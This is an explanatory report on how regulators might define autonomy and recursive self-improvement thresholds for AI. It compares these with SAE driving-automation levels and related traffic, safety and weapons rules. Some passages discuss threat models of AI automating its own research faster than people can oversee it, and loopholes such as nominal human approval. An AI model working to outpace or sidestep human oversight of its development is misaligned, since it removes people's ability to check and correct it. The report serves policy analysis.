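# How regulators define autonomy and recursive self-improvement thresholds for AI systems

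## What a legal threshold on autonomy or self-improvement has to specify

A legal threshold is a stated condition that triggers a duty, a restriction or a ban once someone or something meets it. Lawmakers have long written thresholds for machines that act without a person. The most developed apply to road vehicles and rest on an engineering scale that runs from no driving automation to a car that needs no driver. Legislators, government safety institutes and AI companies are now trying to write comparable thresholds for AI systems that do AI research and so help build their own successors.

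These efforts respond to a worry that as AI systems improve, they could take over more of the research that produces better systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) says the resulting speed-up could outrun people's ability to measure what the systems can do, assess the risks and test safeguards, though it adds that progress could also slow down. Experts disagree about how far this loop can run, as they did at the workshop that led to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI experts, too few to support a confident forecast. Of these, 23 thought that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in machine ability, could follow once AI does the research, and 20 regarded such automation as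 a severe and urgent risk. A legislator who wants a rule in place before the experts agree still has to define what counts as crossing the line, and the terms for doing so are somewhat inconsistent.

### Capability, permission and the human role

The word "autonomy" covers at least three separate facts about an AI system: what it can do, what its owner permits it to do, and what people still do while it works. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first two in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework for AI agents (programs that plan and take actions toward a goal) at ExxonMobil, where they work. The distinction also applies outside the company. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need a manager's approval before starting. The paper argues that scales modelled on the driving levels tend to merge ability and authority into one number.

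Their remedy is to grade each agent twice, from C1 to C5 for what it can technically do and from A1 to A5 for how much freedom the organisation gives it. At A1, a person calls the agent for a single bounded task. At A2, the agent advises and the person acts. At A3, the agent acts, but human approval, reversible steps or some other safeguard limits the damage. At A4, people set goals and limits in advance and no longer watch each step. At A5, they write only the policy within which the agent makes its own decisions. The capability grade sets a ceiling on autonomy, and reviewers decide how far below it to hold the agent, given the possible damage and whether anyone could undo it. Commands to an industrial chemical process, unlike changes to stored code, usually can't be reversed. The company's own data-engineering agent earned a high capability grade, but its reviewers deliberately gave it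 a lower autonomy grade.

Zheng and colleagues attach a human role to each permission grade, such as "eyes on" for A3. The role a person actually plays can differ from the one assigned. A company may require an engineer to approve every change an agent makes, but the engineer may be approving several hundred a day. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore treat a system's effects as depending on four separate factors: its abilities, the actions open to it, the people using it and the safeguards around it.

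Whether a threshold covers what a model can do or what it is allowed to do affects how a regulator can enforce it. Suppose two laboratories have the same model. One uses it to suggest code to its engineers, and the other lets it launch training runs overnight. A test of the model would give the same result at both laboratories. Only a rule about permission or human review would treat them differently, and someone would have to inspect how each laboratory works to enforce it.

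### The steps of an AI research project

"AI research automation" means using AI systems to do the work of developing AI. That work has several parts, and a rule will be hard to apply unless it specifies which parts are covered.

A small AI research project might test whether a language model learns mathematics faster when its training data puts easy problems before hard ones. Somebody first has to choose this question over the many other projects that need the same computers. Somebody then designs the experiment, deciding which models to compare, at what size, and what result would count against the idea. Next, somebody writes the code and runs the experiment, and the run can take weeks of restarting failed machines. Somebody then judges whether any gain is real or a quirk of the test. Finally, somebody decides whether to use the new ordering in the next model the company trains.

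AI performs some of these steps more than others. AISI reports that agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, it says, they also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists agents that cover the whole workflow, from generating an idea to writing the paper.

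Agents that can carry out every step of a research project may still do some of the steps badly. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question and recognising when to abandon an approach. Agents did better in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, though people had set the problem, which was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress on this open problem in AI safety in about a week, and the agents came close to a full solution in more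 than 800 cumulative hours. The two results are consistent if the middle of a project is much easier to hand over to agents than its beginning or end. Salvaggio offers a reason to expect this, which is that developers now train models heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code.

At a company whose AI writes most of the code, as Anthropic says its own does, people may still choose the research questions and decide what goes into the next model. Whether that company has "automated AI research" depends on which step the threshold's drafter meant.

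### Loose and strict meanings of recursive self-improvement

The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He was in favour of building the machine, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

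The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the mechanism its present name, recursive self-improvement, and defined it more sharply. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace the concept to his 2001 and 2007 writings on "seed AI", where it means that a system increases its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later asked how much intelligence a system gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

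Yudkowsky's illustration is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The Chicago pile ran at 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to shut it down after 28 minutes. It was this slow only because a small share of neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing from analogy, but he uses k to sort opinions about AI. If returns on self-improvement are below 1, it dies out because each gain is far harder to achieve than the last. If they are slightly above 1, progress accelerates gradually, as it already does in economies. If they are well above 1 and arrive quickly,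 the result is the intelligence explosion that Good described.

The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used in two senses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it loosely, for any process in which AI helps with AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI helps more. People may take part throughout, because "self" in this sense means only that the process feeds back into itself. AISI uses the term strictly, for the full automation of the process with no human intervention. The Associated Press found the same split among the companies in September 2026, in a report that the Los Angeles Times published as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* Some leading developers count any feedback from AI on model improvement, and others count only AI that works toward that goal fully autonomously.

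Whether recursive self-improvement has already begun depends on whether the term is defined loosely or strictly, not on any dispute about the facts. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, which meets the loose definition. The strict definition has not been met. Business Standard states that no system can design and build its successor without significant human involvement, and AISI likewise says that people still set the priorities. Even Elon Musk, who said in March 2026 that each of his company's Grok models builds the next, conceded that the process was not fully automated.

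A ban that used the loose definition would outlaw work that every large developer does daily, including using coding assistants. A ban that used the strict definition would currently apply to no one, and a developer could avoid it indefinitely by having one person press "approve", unless the law also specified what that person must understand and be able to stop.

The argument about human involvement tends to hide a further ambiguity in the term "recursive self-improvement", which is whether the method of improvement itself improves. Zhang and colleagues use a classification from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In "weak" recursive self-improvement, a system gets better within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns. In the "strong" form, the method also improves. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current self-improving systems in the weak class and find no deployed system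 that has convincingly reached the strong one. This classification does not depend on human involvement. A loop could run without people and still stall after a few rounds, as many experimental ones do, while a loop with people at every step could in principle compound. Drafters who fear loss of human control therefore need a different definition from those who fear speed.

Researchers have also applied the term "recursive self-improvement" to very small things. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found it used for a model that revises an answer before giving it, training on a model's own output, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. Chinese researchers have proposed a five-level scale to organize these uses. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes the scale as rising from human-led development to systems that improve their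 own way of improving. In the same article, Peter Bentley of University College London points out that programs have refined their own performance for decades. He would reserve the term for systems that can also enhance their training and hardware and test the results in the real world, a standard that makes recursive self-improvement a distant prospect.

Salvaggio raises the related difficulty of defining the "self" in self-improvement. It might be one model, a model with its tools, a fleet of agents, or the whole company with its staff and computers. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson's paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the practical task as distinguishing recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and identifying the configurations that call for stronger safeguards. This framing seems right, because a law has to classify actual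 arrangements of people and machines.

### What a threshold can measure

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, regardless of how its owner uses it. OpenAI describes its automated "research intern" as a system that can carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and that description could serve as the wording of such a threshold. A major advantage is that testers can apply the threshold before a model goes into use. However, it ages quickly because, as Zheng and colleagues warn, grades tied to particular benchmarks or model abilities become obsolete as techniques change. A capability test alone also does not show whether a laboratory has handed its research over to AI.

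Delegation thresholds address that gap. They are based on how much research work a developer has actually given to AI, and with how much human review. Anthropic, for example, has stated that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's model research. But the evidence for such a claim is held inside the company, and the figure depends on what is counted. AI's share of lines of code, of tasks and of decisions could be very different at the same laboratory.

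An acceleration threshold most directly addresses the fear that prompted the debate, because it measures how much AI speeds up AI progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a formal version similar to Yudkowsky's k. Its "recursive reproduction number" compares the gain that AI feeds back into research with the rate at which the remaining research problems get harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In this model, the critical point is a property of the whole research system and does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so a capability threshold could fall well before or after it. An acceleration threshold is hard to measure, however. According to the paper, existing evaluations capture parts of the loop but do not show how a gain in AI's research ability changes the productivity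 of the next round. Measuring that would require knowing how fast the work would have gone without the AI.

Existing laws mostly avoid these difficulties by counting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the hardware. But compute is a proxy that tracks the size of a training run and reveals little about whether people or AI systems did the research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* also notes that such agents already make training more efficient. The more they improve it, the stronger the model a developer can build while staying under the limit.

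### Five questions for any threshold

Choosing what to measure is only a small part of drafting a threshold. The rule must also specify who classifies the system, when, on what evidence, and what consequences follow. This applies to a driving standard as much as to a ban on self-improving AI.

A legal threshold on autonomy or self-improvement has to specify what is being assessed as well as the quantity being measured. A model that falls below the threshold on its own may cross it once it has tools, a computing budget and a thousand copies of itself.

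A legal threshold has to specify whether the developer, a public authority or an outside assessor classifies the system. Under Zheng and colleagues' framework, the organisation that wants to use an agent also grades it, which is reasonable for a company managing its own risks. In a statute, the same arrangement would let organisations decide whether the law's obligations apply to them.

The timing of a check matters more for AI research than for most products, because a model can do research inside the company that made it months before release, or without ever being released. A check at the point of sale could therefore come after the model had helped to train its successor. The alternatives are a check before training, a check before internal use, or continuing supervision.

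Evidence that a threshold has been met could include test scores, work logs, staff surveys and outside estimates, but getting access to it is a separate problem. Salvaggio cites a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an independent evaluation organisation. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that one year's benchmark gains would previously have taken two years, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. A regulator relying on the published version could not check METR's conclusion.

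Crossing the threshold can lead to a notice to the authorities, tighter security, outside review, a pause or a ban. The severity of the consequence affects everything else the threshold has to specify. A reporting duty can work with a vague definition, because a wrong classification only creates some paperwork. A ban with the same wording could stop ordinary engineering at one company and miss a fully automated research programme at another.

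## Driving automation levels and the traffic laws that use them

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued the engineering scale for road vehicles in January 2014 as J3016. SAE adapted most of the levels from work by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added one at the top for full automation. It developed the April 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization, which publishes an equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. Using the document is voluntary, and SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal", but lawmakers have used them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) also draw on the levels for scales of autonomy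 in AI agents.

### Four terms and six levels

SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding where and when to travel, which SAE leaves to the user.

J3016 uses the term "object and event detection and response" for watching the road and responding to what happens on it. SAE treats detection as a separate task from steering because a car can hold the centre of its lane accurately and still fail to recognise a mattress lying in it.

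Fallback is the response when the system fails or the vehicle is about to leave the conditions its designers planned for. A person who performs the fallback may carry on driving, but a system has to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on the hazard lamps and calling for roadside help. A system that drives well in normal conditions may not be able to do this.

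A driving automation feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include types of road, speeds, weather, light and a mapped part of a city. A feature that works only in slow traffic on dry motorways has a narrow domain.

An engineer assigns a level by asking five questions in order. Does the system control either steering or speed on a sustained basis? Does it control both at once? Does it also handle detection and response? Does it also perform the fallback? Can it do all this wherever a human driver could? Each "yes" moves the feature up one level.

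| Level | Steering and speed | Detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 1 and 2, the person remains the driver, even with their hands off the wheel. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016 on the NewlyPossible website, explains that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3 and above, SAE calls the system an "automated driving system" because it performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is on.

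The scale covers only "sustained" automation, so it excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. The levels apply to features, not whole cars. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which one the driver has switched on.

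A system at a higher level is not necessarily harder to engineer. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed courses have met the definition of Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather would need much more capable technology because its operational design domain is much less predictable.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), revised in September, keeps the six levels but replaces short names such as "partial driving automation" with descriptions of what the person must do. SAE now describes Level 2 as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". It warns that these descriptions are not the definitions.

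### One motorway system at Levels 2, 3 and 4

A hypothetical car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on motorways in dry weather. Much of its hardware and software could be the same at Level 2, 3 or 4. A crash blocks two of the three lanes ahead of it.

If the feature is Level 2, the driver has to be watching already, and the car isn't required to give a warning. It may detect the crash and slow down, but the driver can't count on that and has to brake or steer if it doesn't.

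If the feature is Level 3, the car has to detect that it can't handle the scene and issue a "request to intervene". It then keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person in the driver's seat, whom SAE calls the "fallback-ready user", may have been reading but has to be alert enough to notice the request, take over and steer around the crash. They must also react to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request.

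With a Level 4 feature engaged, the person in the driver's seat may be asleep. The car might sound an alert to suggest that someone take the wheel, but if nobody does, it pulls over and stops safely on its own. The person counts as a passenger until they choose to drive. If the feature works only on motorways, they will have to drive to continue the trip after the motorway ends.

A Level 3 feature that can usually stop safely by itself is still Level 3. To qualify as Level 4, it must be able to do so whenever necessary within its operational design domain. SAE also rejects fractional levels such as 2.5 because they would make it unclear who must watch the road and who must take over.

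### The maker assigns the level

The manufacturer decides which of these three descriptions applies to its car. SAE says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and they reflect what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. This is because, according to SAE, no complete set of tests can establish a feature's level. A hundred successful emergency stops would not prove that the car can always stop safely, and no test drive can reveal whether the designers were relying on a person to be ready.

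Poor performance does not automatically change a feature's automation level. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle stays at Level 5. The user of a Level 3 feature who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, despite being unable to take over. A company testing a feature that it intends to sell as Level 4 can't call it Level 2 just because an employee supervises the tests.

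This approach is sensible for engineers who need a common vocabulary. In a statute, it lets companies classify their own features, although outsiders have some room to object. For example, SAE accepts that a feature isn't Level 4 if it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. But the evidence for such an objection will usually be in the manufacturer's design documents. SAE also says that failing to meet a level's definition does not make a feature "unsafe" or "non-compliant", since J3016 sets no safety requirements. Legislators who want to require safe cars have to add those requirements themselves.

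### Reporting, permits and the duty to take over

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, used the levels in its Standing General Order of June 2021 to decide which crashes companies must report. For Level 2, a company had to report a serious crash if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before it. A crash counted as serious if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, opened an airbag, left a vehicle needing a tow, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. For Levels 3 to 5, companies also had to report minor crashes. The 30-second window stopped a company from leaving out a crash because the system had switched itself off just before impact. In 2025, NHTSA relaxed the order and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a tow.

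In California, whether a company needs a permit to put a car on the road can depend on the car's automation level. State law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person's active physical control or monitoring, and state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulations link this definition to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company needs one permit to test such a vehicle with a safety driver, another to test it without one, and a third to offer it to the public. It also needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Level 2 features need none of these permits, even if they steer on city streets.

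A 2017 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from the road while a "highly or fully automated" function is driving, provided they stay alert enough to take over without delay. They must take over when the system signals them to, and also when obvious circumstances show that the function is no longer working as intended. This is close to SAE's Level 3, though the Act does not use the number. The person who switches the function on is still legally the driver. The manufacturer must also make a binding declaration in the system description that the vehicle meets the statutory conditions.

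A second German amendment, in 2021, covers vehicles that need no driver, roughly Level 4. It allows them only in defined operating areas that the responsible state authority has approved, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority must license the vehicle. The vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A person called the technical supervisor must be able to shut the vehicle down remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but need not watch it constantly. J3016 does not require this human role at Level 4.

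UN Regulation 157, from June 2020, was the first binding international rule for a Level 3 feature. It covers automated lane keeping, which it at first allowed only up to 60 km/h and only on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. Amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The regulation makes SAE's "several seconds" specific by normally requiring the car to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins an emergency stop. J3016 only assumes that the driver will be ready, but Regulation 157 requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, has fastened the belt and shows signs of being available, such as blinking or moving their head.

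China still uses the levels to determine which requirements apply to a car, but it has added a safety standard. The mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems will take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. Manufacturers must test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on roads. Officials will assess the company's capabilities, review its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use) and run confirmatory tests.

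### Britain's self-driving test and the 2026 UN regulation

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the levels. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its designers intended one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car fails this test, however well it drives, because it depends on someone watching. The maker's intention still matters, as it does under J3016, but the maker must also show that the car can do what the maker claims. The Secretary of State decides whether to authorise the vehicle, under safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers.

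The Act divides responsibility according to whether the journey needs a person who could take over. If it does, that person is the "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the feature is on, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take the wheel when the car properly signals them to. If the journey needs no such person, a licensed operator has to oversee it. In both cases, a company must be responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could confuse people about whether a car drives itself. The government aims to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

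The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations has since adopted a general regulation on automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the vote took place on 24 June 2026. The regulation is number 185 and covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation. A UN Regulation suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, while a Global Technical Regulation can also work in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

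GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposed Global Technical Regulation, under which a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and write a safety case showing that the automated driving system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles and report on them after release. The regulation probably covers more than the "fully driverless" cars described in news reports, because under J3016 every system from Level 3 upwards performs the entire driving task.

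Unlike Regulation 157, the new regulation is not tied to a single feature. Siddartha Khastgir, who works on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, describes it as neutral about technology and use. This makes it more durable than a rule for lane keeping on motorways, but leaves more to the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case. Stefano Ammirati, advocacy director of the motoring federation FIA, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. Regulation 157 appears set to continue alongside them, since a Council of the EU (2026) document lists amendments to it among the proposals for the same June session.

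### Uber and Tesla in California

In a 2016 dispute in California, whether Uber needed a testing permit depended on how its cars were classified. On 14 December, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in modified Volvos without a permit. The company argued that it didn't need one because an employee behind the wheel had to monitor each car, which made the cars similar to a Tesla running Autopilot. The DMV disagreed. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle is based on what the technology can do, and the permit scheme already assumed that a test car would have a person behind the wheel. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona.

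The 2021 edition of J3016 supports the DMV's position. Under the standard's rule on test vehicles, a car that a company is developing to drive without supervision does not drop to Level 2 while an employee supervises it. Otherwise, any developer could avoid a testing law by using the safety driver that the law requires.

Tesla's case is harder, because the company says that the finished product also needs supervision. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, it described the city-streets feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package as Level 2 and said it expected the final release to stay at Level 2. On that basis, Tesla did not need a testing permit for the feature or have to file the reports required of permit holders. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have argued that Tesla's customers were in effect testing a Level 4 feature, because the company had publicly promised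 cars that would drive themselves. If the level follows from design intent, a regulator has to decide which of a company's statements about its intentions to believe, and J3016 doesn't specify how.

In July 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", because neither feature made the car autonomous. An administrative judge agreed and proposed suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December 2025, the DMV adopted the finding but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing. By then, Tesla had added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving. In February 2026, the DMV said Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and announced that it would not suspend the licences. Tesla went to court the same month to have the finding overturned.

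The case left the features at Level 2 and relied on that classification, because the names were misleading only if the cars needed a driver. California therefore policed how Tesla described the features' automation level to customers, without deciding whether Level 2 was correct.

### How well people supervise

A Level 2 feature is safe only if the driver keeps supervising it, even though they rarely have to intervene. Long before such cars existed, psychologists had reason to doubt that people could do this. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, observers watching a moving pointer for occasional double jumps missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour.

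Studies of drivers on real roads have found a similar decline. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. Drivers using a Volvo system that kept the car centred in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Only about half the volunteers had the lane-centring system, so these ratios come from very few people. But the study followed the same drivers over time, so careless volunteers are unlikely to explain the results.

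Morando and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different study design in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021). They compared where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off, using 290 such occasions. While Autopilot was on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving, and they did not compensate with longer looks at the road ahead.

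Fridman and colleagues found evidence more favourable to human supervisors in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They recorded about 323,000 miles of driving in 21 Teslas, roughly a third of it on Autopilot, and studied almost 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot disengaged. They concluded that drivers did not appear to trust the system so much that they stopped responding when it mattered. The study covered much more driving than the other two and measured whether people acted in time, which is more relevant to safety than where they looked. However, the drivers were early owners who had agreed to be filmed, and serious failures are so rare that even 323,000 miles contain very few of them.

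Crash investigations cover those rare failures. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it described 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough data to judge what the driver could have seen. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more before impact, so many of these drivers had time to react and didn't use it. Crash investigations can't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out the trips on which the driver intervened.

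Many users also misunderstand their role. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed regular users of three Level 2 systems. It found that 53 per cent of those using General Motors' Super Cruise, 42 per cent of those using Autopilot and 12 per cent of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. All three systems had the same level and required the same supervision, so the level number alone is not enough for drivers to know what to do. The figures are self-reported, and the three groups of buyers may have differed to begin with.

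Warnings that remind drivers to pay attention have a limited effect. In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 attention warnings. With practice, they learned to respond before the warnings escalated. This kept the system running, but a driver can touch the wheel in time without watching the road.

Trained, paid operators can also stop paying attention. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not correctly predict her path. The operator, whose job was to supervise the car, had been looking at her phone.

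At Level 3, the person doesn't have to watch continuously but must be ready to return to driving quickly. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control in non-urgent situations, which took them between about 2 and 26 seconds. The ten seconds in Regulation 157 would have been enough for a typical participant but not for the slowest. Some may have taken their time because there was no urgency, so the longest delays probably overstate how long people would take in an emergency. They are still a good reason for the regulation to require a safe stop when nobody responds.

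### Objections to the levels

SAE says its levels are categories and do not imply a ranking by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. The definitions support this, but people often read each level as better than the one below and Level 5 as the goal. Numbering the levels from 0 to 5 and calling the last one "full driving automation" encourages this misreading, and SAE could have used names without numbers if it had wanted plain categories.

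A related objection is that a single number describes both who does the driving and under what conditions. SAE concedes that these are separate dimensions and that it combined them for simplicity. To address this, it has the operational design domain stated together with the level. "Level 4" alone could mean a parking feature, a campus shuttle or a citywide taxi service. A law that refers only to the level omits this information, which Germany supplies by approving operating areas.

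The boundary between Levels 4 and 5 can also be unclear. SAE says that a car able to drive anywhere in the United States can still be Level 5 if legal or business reasons keep it from crossing the border. But it also says that an operational design domain may reflect business considerations, such as expected revenue. Suppose a taxi company has a car that could drive anywhere but runs it in one city because only that city is profitable. The car's level then depends on whether the restriction counts as part of its design. Zheng and colleagues criticised scales modelled on the driving levels for this confusion between ability and permission, though in J3016 it arises mainly at the top of the scale.

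Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argue more broadly in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) that the levels present automation as a property of the vehicle and draw attention away from what it depends on, including roads, maps, rules and the people who support it. SAE partly agrees, and advises against the word "autonomous" in part because it hides whether a vehicle relies on outside help. The 2021 revision also added terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). However, a remote worker who advises a stranded taxi does not lower its level, and J3016 does not cover how many such workers a fleet needs, so a regulator would have to ask separately how much human labour a "driverless" service uses.

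SAE has responded most fully to the complaint that ordinary drivers can't tell the levels apart. A consumer chart from SAE International (2021) groups the levels by what the person in the driver's seat must do, separating those that require constant supervision from those that require none. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began as a shared technical vocabulary and gradually put more emphasis on human roles. The September 2026 descriptions continue that change by including the person's duty in each level's short label. These labels may well be clearer than "partial" and "conditional", but drivers will see them only if manufacturers use them in place of their own product names, which J3016 can't require.

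## Tests of human involvement for weapons, ships and medical devices

The driving levels are based on how much of the whole task a person still performs. Rules in three other fields use narrower tests. The Pentagon looks at one critical function, selecting and engaging a target. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began by asking where the people who control a ship are. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a change to approved medical software stays within limits agreed beforehand.

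### Selecting and engaging a target

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator monitors and can override, because they can attack without further input from the operator.

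A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer to impact by itself. Even a missile that locks on after launch can qualify if the crew's procedures make it likely that when the seeker switches on, it will find only the chosen target.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these categories depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the weapon is. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, was arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 had much better computer vision and could adjust their flight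 after losing the pilot's signal. But operators had picked the final target groups on their screens, so the drones are closer to the semi-autonomous category.

An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the operator selected. The directive doesn't specify how tightly bounded a group must be or how long a selection lasts.

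The two definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, but semi-autonomous if it is "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. Some weapons fit both. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that autonomy depends partly on the choice to let a weapon act alone. Zheng and colleagues drew the same distinction between capability and permission for company software. The directive's review rules use permission as the test, because they exempt a semi-autonomous weapon that has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously.

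### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

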